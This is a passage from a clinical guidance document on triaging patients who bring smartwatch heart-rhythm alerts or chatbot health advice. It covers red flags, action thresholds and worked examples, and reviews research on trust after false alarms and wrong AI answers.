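2. Ask whether anyone has validated the source for this question and this kind of patient. If not, leave the first estimate as it was.
3. If so, combine the result with the first estimate, using the likelihood ratio.
4. Choose between acting now, a reference test by a set date, repeating the reading, and no test.
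5. Tell the patient which changes should bring them back, how soon and to whom (safety-netting), and give one named person the job of chasing every outstanding result.

The protocol as a whole is a proposal, though researchers have tested parts of it, almost entirely on heart rhythm alerts. Applying it to chatbot advice is an inference from studies of chatbot accuracy.

### Red flags

A minimum list, drawn from ordinary emergency practice, would include:

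- chest pain that could come from the heart
- fainting or nearly fainting
- breathlessness at rest, or wheezing that a rescue inhaler doesn't relieve
- a drooping face, a weak arm or leg, or slurred speech, even if it has passed
- a sudden, severe headache
- new confusion or drowsiness
- vomiting or deep, rapid breathing in someone with diabetes
- thoughts of suicide
- low oxygen on a medical oximeter, low blood pressure, or a very fast or slow pulse that persists

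Each clinic should settle its own list and cut-offs with the local emergency department.

*Leveraging Apple Watch for Cardiovascular Care*, the American College of Cardiology's guide for clinicians by O'Quinn, Desai and colleagues, also puts symptoms first. Patients who faint or nearly faint should seek urgent care even if they have recorded an ECG and are waiting for the clinic's reply.

Some people with red-flag symptoms will use a slow channel unless somebody stops them. In *Initial findings from an online diagnostic service for smart device ECGs*, Badertscher, Isenegger and colleagues describe 341 tracings that watch owners sent to an online clinic. Chest pain prompted about 14 of them (4%) and near-fainting about 3 (1%). A single tracing can't rule out a heart attack, so a clinic that accepts uploads should ask about red flags before the patient can attach a file.

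### Whether the source suits the question and the patient

A cleared feature may still be unsuitable for a particular patient. In their guide, O'Quinn and colleagues note that Apple intends its irregular-rhythm notification for people aged 22 and over who have no diagnosis of AF. They advise against relying on the watch to investigate fainting that may have a cardiac cause, to look for AF after a stroke, to identify other abnormal rhythms, or to decide on a drug such as an anticoagulant. Apple paid for the guide, so its list of unsuitable uses is more persuasive than its list of suitable ones.

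The same label can also deserve different weight in different patients. *Patient-Led Smartwatch ECG Follow-Up Strategy After AF Ablation* (Ahluwalia, Abbass et al., 2026) reports that 96% of the tracings the watch labeled as AF did show AF in people who had undergone ablation for it. *A mobile one-lead ECG device incorporated in a symptom-driven remote arrhythmia monitoring* (Selder, Breukel et al., 2018) reports that 80% of a handheld device's AF labels were correct in a Dutch monitoring program for palpitations and known rhythm problems. In EQUAL, whose older participants had no known AF, the figure was only 54%. EQUAL's figure counts patients and the others count tracings, but much of the gap probably reflects how common AF was in each group.

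Labels that mean the software could not classify a tracing need particular care. In the ablation trial, 119 tracings were labeled "high heart rate", and specialists found AF in 68 of them. A patient could easily take that label to mean "fast, but not AF". The clinic should treat it as no result and have someone read the tracing.

The clinic needs to know which chatbot and version the patient used, and whether the patient gave it a full history. If nobody can establish this, the advice shouldn't change the estimate, but the clinician should still consider any new symptom in the transcript.

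### The threshold for acting

Suppose the probability of illness is p. Acting helps the patient if they are ill and harms them if they are well, so the expected gain is p × benefit and the expected loss is (1 − p) × harm. Acting is worthwhile when the gain exceeds the loss, which happens when

p > harm ÷ (harm + benefit)

Here, harm means the harm of acting when the patient is well, and benefit means the benefit of acting when the patient is ill, minus any side effects. Both must be in the same units.

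For a suspected stroke, acting means calling an ambulance and scanning the brain. This may spare a person with a stroke from permanent disability, while a well person loses an afternoon, has a fright and receives a small dose of radiation. If the benefit is 50 times the harm, the threshold for acting is a 1 ÷ 51, or about 2%, chance of stroke. If the benefit is only 25 times the harm, the threshold rises only to about 4%.

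Because these thresholds are low, reassurance can't cancel a red flag. Suppose a man with slurred speech has a 40% chance of a stroke, and a chatbot tells him he can wait. Even the most reassuring likelihood ratio calculated from Hua and colleagues' tests, 0.07, would lower his chance only to about 4.5%, which is above both thresholds. Applying that ratio would also count much of his history twice, once in the 40% estimate and again in the chatbot's advice.

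The threshold for starting a long-term drug is higher because the drug can seriously harm a well person for as long as they take it. Stump and colleagues report that in ARTESiA, a trial in people with device-detected silent AF, the stroke rate was 0.64% a year with the anticoagulant apixaban and 1.02% with aspirin, a difference of 0.38 strokes per 100 people a year. Suppose apixaban also causes an extra 0.5 major bleeds per 100 people a year, and that a stroke is twice as bad as a major bleed (both figures are invented).

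- The harm to a person without AF is 0.5.
- The benefit to a person with AF is 2 × 0.38 − 0.5, or 0.26.
- The threshold is 0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 0.26), or about 66%.

If a stroke is three times as bad as a bleed, the threshold falls to 44%. If the two are equally bad, the drug does more harm than good, and even a certain diagnosis would not justify it. This is one reason doctors disagree about treating brief, silent AF even when no one disputes the tracing.

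For someone whose AF carries a stroke risk of 2% a year, the threshold drops to about 19% if the drug prevents two-thirds of those strokes and the other assumptions stay the same. An AF label on an older patient's watch is right about half the time, well above that threshold, so prescribing at once may seem justified.

But the formula compares acting only with doing nothing, and here the doctor can check first. At 2% a year, the risk of a stroke in any one week is about 1 in 2,600. Waiting a few days for someone to read the tracing therefore adds very little risk, while a wrong diagnosis could commit the patient to years of unnecessary treatment. In a suspected stroke, however, treatment becomes less effective with every minute of delay, so the patient has to enter the emergency pathway before anyone knows whether it is a stroke.

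Each test also has a threshold, the probability of illness that justifies doing it. The threshold for a 12-lead ECG is low because the test does almost no direct harm. A week of monitoring uses equipment that another patient may need, so its harm includes the delay to that patient. Johnson and colleagues report that a week of monitoring finds AF in 9% to 10% of unselected clinic patients. It found AF in about a third of the watch owners who received a notification and returned a patch. Ranking patients by yield alone would put people with notifications first, but many of them are at low risk of stroke, so a clinic short of monitors should rank patients by expected benefit.

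None of these quantities has an exact value, and patients weigh them differently. Someone who nursed a parent after a stroke may accept a much greater risk of bleeding to avoid having one themselves. The calculation is most useful for showing whether two people disagree about the probability of illness or about the harms.

### Choosing among the four actions

The table applies the protocol to six patients. The deadlines are suggestions.

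| Patient | Estimate after the reading or advice | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Man of 36, asthma not relieved by his inhaler; a chatbot advises waiting | Red flag, so no calculation | Emergency assessment now |
| Man of 70 with high blood pressure; his watch labels an ECG as AF | About even | Doctor reads the tracing the same day; 12-lead ECG and longer monitoring if doubt remains |
| Woman of 62, well, with a hypertension alert | About 80% | Clinic cuff within a week, then seven days of home readings |
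| Woman of 30, well, with one irregular-pulse alert | Low | 12-lead ECG within two weeks; she records an ECG if the alert returns |
| Man of 45, well, with one low oxygen reading on a cold night | Low | Repeat the same day with a warm hand and a medical oximeter |
| Woman of 40, well, whose readiness score has dropped | Unchanged | No test |

Repeating a reading makes sense when the first one may have been a technical failure and a short wait is safe. In the ablation trial, people who got an unclassified tracing usually recorded another the same day. The paper reports that 69% of these repeats received a definite label, though 45% is also a possible reading of its raw counts.

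The clinician should decide in advance how many repeat tracings are needed. Otherwise a worried patient may keep recording until something looks abnormal, and a busy clinic may stop at the first normal result. Because AF comes and goes, someone should review any abnormal tracing in the set, even if the last one was normal.

### What researchers have tested

*Evaluation of atrial fibrillation using wearable device signals and home blood pressure* (Pastapur, Pescatore and colleagues, 2023), a University of Michigan study, is the closest thing to a trial of this protocol. The researchers had given participants an Apple Watch and a home blood pressure monitor that could also detect an irregular pulse. For less than four months in 2019, they asked participants to report any irregular-rhythm alert from either device. Of the 2,615 people who enrolled in that period, 97 reported one, and 86 of them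 were eligible for follow-up. At least 71 of the 86 alerts came from the blood pressure monitor, so the study provides little evidence about watch notifications.

The team reached 76 people and asked about symptoms. A clinician referred anyone with worrying symptoms to urgent care or the emergency department. Two people had already received an AF diagnosis from their own doctors. The team asked the other 74 to record six watch ECGs, ideally two a day for three days, and a clinician read them. Anyone with an abnormal or unclear result received a seven-day monitor.

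Of the 59 people who sent at least one ECG, 54 had a normal or merely slow rhythm and needed no monitor. Three tracings showed AF and two were inconclusive. The researchers searched the medical records three years later and found one more case of AF. That person's ECGs had been inconclusive, and the monitor had shown a different fast rhythm.

Pastapur and colleagues calculate that negative results were correct in 55 of 56 people, or 98%. This is encouraging, but at least 93% of the 59 people tested had no AF diagnosis, so a negative result would usually have been correct anyway. With only 56 people, the true error rate for negative results could be nearly 10%, and a search of medical records can't find silent, undiagnosed AF. The researchers also report that all three positive results were correct, but one of those three people had a normal rhythm throughout the week of monitoring and no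 AF diagnosis three years later.

A larger weakness was that 10 of the 86 people couldn't be reached and another 15 never sent an ECG. So nearly three in ten dropped out before the main test, even though a research team was following up with them.

| Part of the protocol | What researchers have tested | What remains inference |
|---|---|---|
| Red flags first | Pastapur and colleagues used a symptom screen but didn't report how well it worked | The list, and the rule that a device can't lower urgency |
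| Validity check | Accuracy of some rhythm and blood pressure alerts | Leaving the estimate unchanged when a source has no such evidence |
| Combining with the first estimate | Likelihood ratios for a few alerts | That clinicians can do this reliably in a short visit |
| Four actions | Watch ECGs followed by a seven-day monitor, for rhythm alerts | The thresholds, the deadlines and everything about chatbot advice |
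| Follow-up | Review of tracings within 24 hours, in EQUAL | That chasing results prevents missed illness |

### A thousand contacts under three policies

A calculation with invented figures can show the protocol's benefits and drawbacks. Suppose 1,000 people contact a clinic because of a wearable reading or a chatbot's advice, and 74 of them are ill.

| Group | People | Ill | Action under the protocol |
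|---|---|---|---|
| Red flag | 40 | 12 | Reference test the same day |
| No red flag, validated source, high estimate | 160 | 48 | Reference test by a set date |
| No red flag, validated source, low estimate | 300 | 9 | Repeat the reading; reference test if it is abnormal again |
| No red flag, no validated source | 500 | 5 | No test; come back if symptoms appear |

The 30% illness rate in the second group is close to the share of notified people whose ECG patch showed AF in the Apple and Fitbit studies. The other assumptions are:

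- "Ill" means having an illness that the reference test can find and that early care would help.
- The reference test finds 90% of ill people and wrongly flags 5% of well people.
- A repeat reading is abnormal in 70% of ill people and 10% of well people.
- In the group with no test, 60% of the ill and 5% of the well come back with new symptoms, in time for a reference test to help.
- The clinic recognizes every red flag, and everyone completes the tests and repeats that the clinic asks for.

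The clinic could instead give everyone a reference test, or send everyone away on the grounds that gadgets and chatbots are unreliable.

| Policy | Reference tests | Well people tested | Well people wrongly flagged by the test | Illnesses missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investigate all | 1,000 | 926 | 46 | 7 |
| Ignore all | 0 | 0 | 0 | 74 |
| Protocol | 263 | 194 | 10 | 12 |

The protocol misses about four more illnesses than testing everyone does, but it uses 737 fewer reference tests and wrongly flags 37 fewer well people. It also requires 300 people to repeat a reading. For each additional illness found, testing everyone would take about 174 more tests and wrongly flag about nine more well people. That may be worth it if the illness is dangerous and the test is a blood pressure cuff, but it is hard to defend if the test is a week of heart monitoring.

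Ignoring everyone is an extreme policy that would miss 74 illnesses. A doctor who dismisses every device but responds to red flags would still miss about 63, because most of the ill people in this example have no red flag.

Suppose instead that only 80% of people without red flags complete each test or repeat, about the share who sent Pastapur and colleagues at least one ECG. The protocol then misses 23 illnesses instead of 12, and investigating everyone misses 19 instead of 7. Incomplete tests add about 11 missed illnesses under either policy, far more than the difference of four between the policies. A clinic with a spare hour of staff time would probably do better to spend it phoning people who haven't had their test than debating who should be tested.

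### Services that already review tracings

Several organized services do part of this work for heart rhythms. HartWacht, a Dutch program that also handled the tracings in EQUAL, is the longest-running of those described here. Selder and colleagues report that in its first 15 months, 233 patients sent 5,982 ECGs from a handheld device, or roughly 19 per working day. The staff consisted of one full-time nurse, a cardiologist for about two hours a week and an assistant for a few minutes a day.

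In EQUAL, if the cardiologist agreed that a tracing showed AF or another important rhythm problem, the team called the patient to ask about symptoms. The patient's own cardiologist made all treatment decisions. TCTMD reports that every patient diagnosed with AF started an anticoagulant. Emergency department visits were slightly less common in the watch group (5.9% versus 8.3%), but the difference could easily be due to chance.

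The Basel Wearable Clinic, part of a Swiss university hospital, accepts ECGs from the public. Stump and colleagues, who work at the hospital, explain that users can upload tracings from any approved device and receive a specialist's report with advice on what to do next. The clinic charges 20 Swiss francs per tracing, according to heise online's *Clinic in Basel examines ECG from the Apple Watch*. Badertscher and colleagues found atrial fibrillation in 16% of the first 341 tracings and some abnormality in half. But these users were mostly men, and most had palpitations, so the figures don't apply to everyone who owns a watch.

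Ahluwalia and colleagues tested a different arrangement in 168 patients after ablation at a London hospital. Half received standard follow-up. The others recorded a watch ECG daily and whenever they had symptoms, and chose which tracings to send to a secure mailbox. Three health professionals, two of them accredited to interpret ECGs, handled the tracings.

| Service | Who reads the tracings | Time to review or reply | Tracings sent |
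|---|---|---|---|
| EQUAL | Two cardiac nurses, then a cardiologist | Within 24 hours | Median 21 per patient in six months |
| HartWacht, 2017–2018 | Nurse, assistant and supervising cardiologist | Within one working day | Median 28 per patient a year |
| Basel Wearable Clinic | Heart-rhythm specialist | Within a few hours | Average 1.7 per user |
| Ablation trial | Three research staff | Expected within 72 hours | Median 1.9% of those recorded |

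The Basel reply time comes from Rosenfluh's *Kardiologie Basel Wearable Clinic schweizweit erstes digitales Zentrum zur Diagnostik von Herzrhythmusstoerungen*, a Swiss announcement of the service. The later paper *Can eHealth programs for cardiac arrhythmias be scaled-up* gives a reply time of 48 hours for HartWacht.

The workload depends largely on who decides what to send. Patients in the ablation trial recorded a median of 170 ECGs in a year but sent very few. Watch owners with palpitations sent an average of 1.3 tracings each in *A Prospective Real-World Study Evaluating the Feasibility and Diagnostic Yield*. Leaving the choice to patients saves staff time, but it lets the watch's labels influence which tracings a clinician sees. Patients in the ablation trial were less likely to send tracings labeled "sinus rhythm", and 28% of them never sent any.

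A clinic could also save time by not reading tracings that the software labels normal. In HartWacht's data, this would have cut the reading by 59% but missed 13 tracings with an abnormal rhythm, about 1% of those the team identified, not counting extra beats. Selder and colleagues think this is acceptable when the only question is AF, but want someone to read every tracing when the cause of the symptoms is unknown. Their software had failed to classify six tracings that showed complete heart block, a failure of the electrical signal between the upper and lower chambers.

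The ablation trial provides the best evidence that such a service can affect more than the number of diagnoses. The American College of Cardiology's *Patient-Led Smartwatch ECG Follow Up Post AFib Ablation* (2026) reports that doctors first detected returning AF after a median of 116 days in the watch group and 132 in the standard group. In the watch group, unplanned hospital admissions were 54% lower (95% confidence interval 18% to 75%) and there were about half as many Holter recordings. But the trial took place at one hospital, everyone knew which group they were in, and all the patients already had an AF diagnosis. A clinic shouldn't expect the same results from healthy people with a first alert.

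### Nights and weekends

Patients record ECGs when they feel symptoms, often when the clinic is closed. HartWacht received 51% of its tracings between 5 p.m. and 8 a.m. Its nurse worked weekdays from 8 to 5, and a cardiologist who could see the tracings was available at all hours for emergencies. In the ablation trial, staff reviewed out-of-hours tracings during the next working period.

*How telemonitoring impacts the responsibilities of patients and healthcare professionals in cardiology* (Meier, Bak and colleagues, 2026) describes a program from the same Dutch group of clinics that now serves about 4,000 patients. Staff review ECGs only during office hours, and the program tells patients to call the emergency number or go to the hospital if uncertain. The researchers interviewed 30 patients and staff. In all the viewpoints they identified, patients were responsible for sending accurate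 measurements, but the viewpoints differed on how far patients should understand the results and raise the alarm themselves. A nurse may therefore rely on a patient to call when the patient assumes that the nurse is watching.

Patients can die when their recordings don't reach a clinician. Meier and colleagues cite an American case in which ECGs from a home monitoring device did not reach the treating cardiologists, and two patients died and hundreds had complications. Stump and colleagues say that responsibility for recordings made outside office hours still needs clarifying.

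A clinic can safely either pay someone to read messages at night and on weekends or tell patients that nobody does. Checking the inbox only occasionally during those hours is more dangerous, because a patient who gets a quick reply one Saturday will expect another. When nobody is reading messages, an automatic reply should give the time of the next review, the red flags and the emergency number. A clinic without weekend staff can't promise a reply within 24 hours, because a message sent at 5 p.m. on Friday could wait 63 hours, until 8 a.m. on Monday.

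During working hours, each message needs a named person to read it and a deputy. O'Quinn and colleagues advise agreeing on the recipient in advance, telling the patient how long a reply may take, and having the patient send a practice ECG during a visit. They also recommend sending the original PDF, because a screenshot may be hard to read and has no time stamp. The same arrangements would suit chat transcripts, although their guide doesn't cover them.

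### Patients without devices

A service built around one brand excludes many people. Ahluwalia and colleagues screened 449 patients for the ablation trial and excluded 192 because they had no iPhone. In an initial survey, 95% of those patients had a smartphone from another maker, so accepting other devices would have avoided many of these exclusions. That wouldn't help people who have no smartphone or can't use one.

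Lending equipment is another option. The Dutch program lends patients the devices they need and charges €170 for each 120 days. Insurance covers this only after patients have spent at least €385 of their own money on health care that year, so some may pay the full price. Patients also need a compatible phone or tablet.

The protocol can be unfair even if the clinic buys nothing. A smartwatch owner may arrive with an alert, a date and a tracing, while another patient can only describe a fluttering chest. If staff find the alert easier to act on, the smartwatch owner gets the monitor first. To prevent this, the clinic should use the same red flags, thresholds and deadlines for everyone, and let patients reach the same nurse by phone. Checking pulse and cuff blood pressure at routine visits would also find some illness in older people, who are less likely to own a smartwatch.

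### How the protocol can fail

The most dangerous failure is missing a red flag at the first contact, because every later step assumes the patient can wait. This could happen because the patient never mentions the symptom, or because a normal reading makes the person taking the call less worried. The protocol can also fail gradually if staff order tests that nobody completes, or become so used to false alarms that they put real ones in the "no test" group.

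| Failure | Audit figure |
|---|---|
| Staff miss red flags | Emergency admissions and deaths within seven days among people classed as non-urgent |
| A normal reading or reassuring chat lowers the urgency | Share of people with a red flag who had an urgent assessment, with and without such reassurance |
| Tests don't happen | Share of reference tests completed by the set date |
| Messages or results sit unread | Median and longest time from arrival to review, with nights and weekends separate |
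| The clinic tests too many people | Reference tests per confirmed illness, for each kind of alert or advice |
| The clinic tests too few | Illness diagnosed within a year among people who had no test |
| Patients repeat readings until one is normal | Number of repeats per patient, and abnormal tracings that nobody reviewed |
| People without devices wait longer | Time to the reference test for patients with the same symptoms, with and without a device |

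The clinic should read these figures together. If only 2% of its heart monitors find anything, it is probably testing too freely. If 80% do, it may be testing only the obvious cases and missing others, which the one-year figure would help reveal. The median review time can also hide the most serious delays. If a clinic reads 95 messages within an hour and leaves five for a week, its median is still no more than an hour.

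Missed illness is the hardest failure to count, because untested people leave few records. The clinic can draw a random sample of them each year and check for later diagnoses, as Pastapur and colleagues did after three years. It should also contact some of them, since a patient may have received the diagnosis elsewhere. Even if the clinic checks 100 people and finds no missed illness, the true rate could be as high as about 3%, three times the rate assumed for the untested group in the worked example. Checking 500 and finding none would lower that limit to about 0.6%, so small clinics may need to pool their results.

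## Explaining a false alarm or a wrong answer, and what it does to trust

Any triage protocol will send some well people for tests and reassure a few who are ill, and someone then has to explain to the patient what happened. The explanation can affect the patient's trust in the device or chatbot, the patient's trust in the doctor, and the doctor's trust in what patients bring next time. These can change separately. After a false alarm, a patient may stop believing her watch but think more highly of the doctor who explained the error, while the doctor may become less willing to look at the next patient's watch.

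Patients can trust a chatbot or a wearable too much or too little. Yarza Navarro-Schär's *When the Chatbot Becomes the Doctor* describes a Florida lawsuit over a pulmonary embolism, in which a man alleges that ChatGPT reinforced his decision to stay at home even when people around him urged him to go to the hospital. If this is accurate, he trusted the chatbot far too much. A patient who ignores a watch's second alert because the first was false may trust the watch too little.

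### How false alerts affect patients

The most direct evidence comes from *False Atrial Fibrillation Alerts from Smartwatches* (Tran, Filippaios and colleagues, 2023), which analyzed 80 stroke survivors aged 50 or over. They wore a Samsung watch with a research app for 14 days, along with an ECG patch so the researchers could check each alert against a simultaneous recording. Ten people received a total of 35 false AF alerts, 13 of which went to one person.

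Over the two weeks, these ten people's ratings of their physical health fell by 7.5 points relative to those of the 70 people who had no alerts (p = 0.02). On this scale, the general population usually averages 50, with a standard deviation of 10. The ten people's confidence in managing their symptoms also fell, by 8.3 points relative to the others (p = 0.004). Anxiety, mental health and medication use did not differ measurably between the groups.

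Most of the decline occurred in the five people who had more than two false alerts. Their physical health ratings fell by 14 points, compared with one point for the five who had one or two. The researchers describe this as a dose-response relationship, but in groups this small, one or two people having a bad fortnight could produce the difference. They also tested six outcomes, and only the loss of confidence would remain statistically significant after a standard correction for that many tests.

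The study can't show that the alerts caused either change, because the researchers didn't adjust for other differences between the groups. Eleven of the 35 false alerts coincided with other irregular rhythms, such as extra beats. People can feel these, so the rhythm itself may have made them feel worse. Some may also have had real AF when the watch wasn't monitoring them. Another possible explanation, from Tran and colleagues, is that people lose confidence because they don't know how to handle an alert and can't make the alerts stop, problems that doctors could do something about.

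A watch doesn't have this effect on everyone. In the same trial, people who had already owned a smartwatch reported better physical health over the study period, according to *Technology engagement is associated with higher perceived physical well-being in stroke patients*. Their anxiety levels didn't differ from the others'.

Anxiety does appear when researchers ask about the alert itself. In the Michigan study of irregular-pulse alerts, most of them from a blood pressure monitor, Pastapur and colleagues found mild anxiety in 26 of the 76 people they reached and moderate anxiety in six. The study had no comparison group and didn't measure whether the team's follow-up made anyone less anxious.

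### Wearables and worry in people who already have AF

*Wearable Devices, Health Care Use, and Psychological Well-Being* (2024) compared 83 patients with AF who used a wearable with 89 who didn't, using a survey and nine months of medical records. The patients' average age was 73. The wearable users monitored their symptoms more, were more preoccupied with them and had more concerns about treatment. They also had more ECGs, heart ultrasounds and ablations, and messaged or phoned their doctors more often. One in five users felt anxious and always contacted a doctor after an irregular-rhythm notification.

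The researchers matched users with similar nonusers before comparing their health care, but matching can't remove differences that nobody recorded. For example, worried people may be more likely to buy a watch. Worry is common in AF. *Symptom Preoccupation in Atrial Fibrillation and its Association With Quality of Life*, an online survey of 409 Swedish patients, found that 37% were preoccupied with their symptoms and that this preoccupation was associated with 1.67 times as much health care use.

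A much larger matched study has the same limitation. *Association of Wearable Device Use With Pulse Rate and Health Care Use* followed 16,320 patients with AF for 90 days. Wearable users received more care, particularly ablations, but had similar pulse rates to nonusers. Some of the extra care may have been useful, since ablation can relieve symptoms without changing the average pulse. UNC Health's *Wearable devices can increase health anxiety* (2024), an account of the smaller study, says it is unclear whether the patients who contacted their doctors needed to be seen, or whether anxiety made their symptoms worse.

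Watches also reassure people. In interviews for *Patient experiences with a smartwatch 1L-ECG versus traditional Holter monitoring*, a normal result from the watch's software made patients feel safe, while an abnormal one could make them anxious. Some patients in *Experiences of Patients With Atrial Fibrillation Using Technology to Personalize Self-Care Decision-Making* valued a watch because it confirmed what their symptoms suggested and helped them decide whether to cut down on alcohol or caffeine. Nobody has a good estimate of how the reassurance compares with the distress. El-Medany and colleagues point out that many studies of AI-assisted wearable ECGs report accuracy without measuring the effects of false alerts.

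### Whether people notice that a chatbot is wrong

Clinicians can check an AF alert against a reference test, but a wrong chatbot answer may look just like a right one. In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) took 150 patients' questions from an online health service where doctors reply, and had GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, answer them too. Four physicians rated the accuracy of the AI's answers. In one experiment, 96 laypeople each judged ten answers without knowing who had written them.

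| Source of the answer | Judged valid | Trustworthiness (1–5) | Would follow the advice (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor | 81% | 3.85 | 3.68 |
| AI, high accuracy | 95% | 4.26 | 4.00 |
| AI, low accuracy | 87% | 4.06 | 3.85 |

People trusted low-accuracy AI answers about as much as doctors' answers. The AI answers scored slightly higher, but the differences weren't statistically significant, so the Digital Health Insights headline *MIT study finds patients trust AI medical advice more than doctors* (2025) goes too far when it adds "even when it's wrong". In a separate experiment, people correctly identified whether a doctor or an AI had written an answer only about half the time, no better than guessing.

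The "low accuracy" category may also include answers that were vague rather than wrong, since an answer could fall into it if three physicians said "maybe" and one said "yes". The doctors' answers were short forum replies, and the participants only imagined that they had asked the questions. The basic result still plausibly applies to patients, because it agrees with Xu and colleagues' finding that laypeople followed a wrong AI answer more readily when it came with an explanation than when it was given without one.

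### When the doctor and the AI disagree

Two experiments tested how disagreement affects trust in the doctor. In *When AI Disagrees* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026), 135 US adults had an online stress-management session with "Dr. Alex", a chatbot playing a human doctor. At the end, Dr. Alex offered to consult an AI assistant, which either agreed or disagreed with the recommended therapy. Agreement made the recommendation more credible, while disagreement made the medical advice seem more uncertain, which was associated with lower trust in the doctor.

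The published abstract reports that agreement also made the doctor seem lazier, but Penn State's own account, *AI disagreement may shake patient trust in doctors*, attributes that impression to disagreement. The abstract is probably more reliable, but clinicians shouldn't base anything on this detail until the discrepancy is resolved.

In the second and larger experiment, *Patient Reactions to Artificial Intelligence–Clinician Discrepancies*, Madanay, O'Donohue and Zikmund-Fisher asked 1,606 US adults to imagine having a scan for lung cancer. Each read one of four versions of the results, in which the radiologist recommended either another scan in six months or more testing immediately.

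| Version of the results | Agreement with the radiologist (1–6) | Chose the test the radiologist recommended | Rating of the radiologist (1–10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologist only | 4.57 | 63% | 7.45 |
| Radiologist and AI agreed | 4.55 | 63% | 7.55 |
| Radiologist recommended more testing than the AI | 4.63 | 65% | 7.58 |
| Radiologist recommended less testing than the AI | 4.01 | 48% | 6.82 |

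Only the radiologist who recommended less testing than the AI lost support, although the two had measured the same lump at 7 mm and 9 mm. Agreement with the radiologist who recommended more testing varied. It was higher than average among people who generally want every possible treatment and lower among people who prefer to wait. But those who prefer to wait didn't particularly favor the radiologist who recommended waiting when the AI had found a higher risk of cancer.

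A doctor who explains a false alarm is usually recommending less testing or treatment than the watch or chatbot seemed to call for. Madanay and colleagues warn that clinicians may feel pressure to agree with the AI or order more tests to avoid a bad reaction from the patient. A doctor who notices this pressure should go back to the written estimate and the threshold for testing, because neither depends on whether the patient will be pleased.

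None of these experiments involved a real visit at which a patient brought advice. In the two experiments on disagreement, the AI's opinion came through the doctor or the hospital, and participants had no history with either. Patients may trust a chatbot more than these participants trusted the AI if they chose it themselves, and less if they have known their doctor for years.

Interviews with real patients suggest that conflicting advice can reduce trust in the chatbot rather than in the physician. In *The Use of Artificial Intelligence Chatbots by Newly Diagnosed Cancer Patients*, patients trusted a chatbot more when its answers matched what their physician had said and less when they conflicted. But people who have just started cancer treatment depend heavily on their doctors, and the interviews can't establish cause.

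### The doctor's trust in the next alert

Doctors can also misjudge advice because of its label. In a study by Shekar and colleagues, three physicians who knew which answers came from AI rated them lower than doctors' answers for accuracy, strength and completeness. Six other physicians who didn't know the source found no significant difference. The groups were small and made up of different people, so this evidence is preliminary. A doctor can guard against this possible bias by asking how the same suggestion would sound coming from a colleague.

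Experience with false alarms can mislead doctors too. Suppose only 3% of alerts in healthy young runners are true. A doctor who sees 20 such alerts has a 54% chance of seeing no true ones, so 20 false alerts in a row would not be unusual. Such a run is also no guide to whether a 70-year-old man's alert is true. In the EQUAL trial of older patients, about half the people whose watch reported AF had it. At that rate, 20 consecutive reports would all be false about once in a million times. Doctors should therefore keep separate impressions of alerts in young, healthy people and alerts in older people at risk.

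### Whether trust recovers

Trust in an AI can recover at least partly within a single session. In *Are you willing to forgive generative AI doctors?* by Chen, Luo and Yin, 512 people in China read a conversation in which an AI doctor gave advice that conflicted with what they already knew, then tried to put things right. Trust recovered more when the AI took responsibility than when it blamed outside causes, and more when it offered emotional support than when it offered only information. But when the AI took responsibility, information worked better than emotional support.

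Sen and Lee (2026), in *Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust*, tested who should correct a chatbot's mistake. A friendly chatbot told 120 people a false health claim, such as that spinach is an exceptionally good source of iron. Later, the same chatbot, an "expert" chatbot or a web page corrected it. All three corrected the false belief about equally well. People who heard the correction from the original chatbot rated its trustworthiness at 5.6 out of 7, compared with 4.8 in the other two groups.

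Sen and Lee conclude that self-correction avoids damage to the chatbot's credibility. But the experiment had no group without an error and measured credibility only at the end, so it can't show whether self-correction fully restored trust. It does suggest that a doctor can correct a chatbot's mistake without getting the chatbot to correct itself. If the patient does get the chatbot to correct itself, the patient might even end up trusting it too much.

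Research on robots has found similar results. *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)* (2026) summarizes earlier studies in which trust partly recovered after a robot's failure. An explanation with an apology was among the most effective responses, and specific explanations worked better than general acknowledgments. A robot dropping a cup is very different from a doctor missing a clot, so these findings only weakly support advice to clinicians.

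No study appears to have followed patients for weeks or months after a false alert or a wrong chatbot answer to see whether they trusted the source again, or whether the doctor's explanation made a difference.

### What happens after a dismissal

Many patients say they don't tell their doctor about using AI because they fear a bad reaction. *Generative AI use before medical visits* (Wójcik, Rulkiewicz and Domienik-Karłowicz, 2026) surveyed 1,044 Polish adults, recruited mostly through Instagram. Of the 519 who had used AI before a medical visit, 428 (82%) said they hadn't told the doctor. The most common reasons were fear of a negative reaction (88% of the 428) and not wanting to undermine the doctor's authority (73%). Thirty percent said one reason was that the doctor hadn't asked.

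These figures don't apply to Polish patients in general, because the sample was young and interested in technology. The survey didn't confirm that the visits took place, so some of the 428 may never have had a chance to tell a doctor. It also didn't establish whether they feared a bad reaction because they had already experienced one.

No study appears to have tested the question that matters most to clinicians, which is whether patients disclose less or delay care the next time they are ill after a doctor dismisses a wearable reading or chatbot advice. *The Parallel Consultation*, a review of chatbot use in psychiatry, calls the effects of nondisclosure on diagnosis, treatment and the relationship with the doctor a "working hypothesis". In Zocdoc's vendor survey, patients with a doctor they trusted were 17% less likely to hide their AI use and 40% more likely to book an appointment after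 using it. But people who are generally more open may both trust their doctors and tell them more.

To settle this, researchers would need to record how doctors respond when patients bring chatbot advice or a wearable reading, then follow those patients until their next illness. Until someone does, the possible harm is reason enough not to dismiss what patients bring, since listening for a minute takes little effort.

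### Poor access or falling trust

Doctors disagree about what chatbot use reveals about their relationship with patients. Some think people turn to chatbots because care is hard to reach, while others think chatbots are weakening trust in doctors.

Robert Shpiner, a UCLA physician, holds a version of the first view. In Patient Care Online's *Patient AI Use and the Decline of Physician Trust*, he argues that trust depends on practical matters, such as how easily patients can get an appointment and how quickly someone answers their messages. He sees chatbot use as one sign of distrust rather than its underlying cause. The article cites a survey of US adults in which 71.5% placed a lot of trust in doctors and hospitals in April 2020, but only 40.1% did so by January 2024. ChatGPT was released in November 2022, so it can't explain any decline before then. Trust may also have been unusually high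 in April 2020 because it was early in the pandemic.

KFF's poll partly supports the access view. Trouble getting care was a major reason for some people to ask AI about their health, especially those under 30. But far more named speed, which even people with a good doctor may want late at night. Sim (2026), in *What Patients Are Really Looking for When They Turn to AI*, quotes Ashwin Ramaswamy, who led the test of ChatGPT Health, saying patients want "relief from the burden of uncertainty". Faster appointments would provide only some of that relief.

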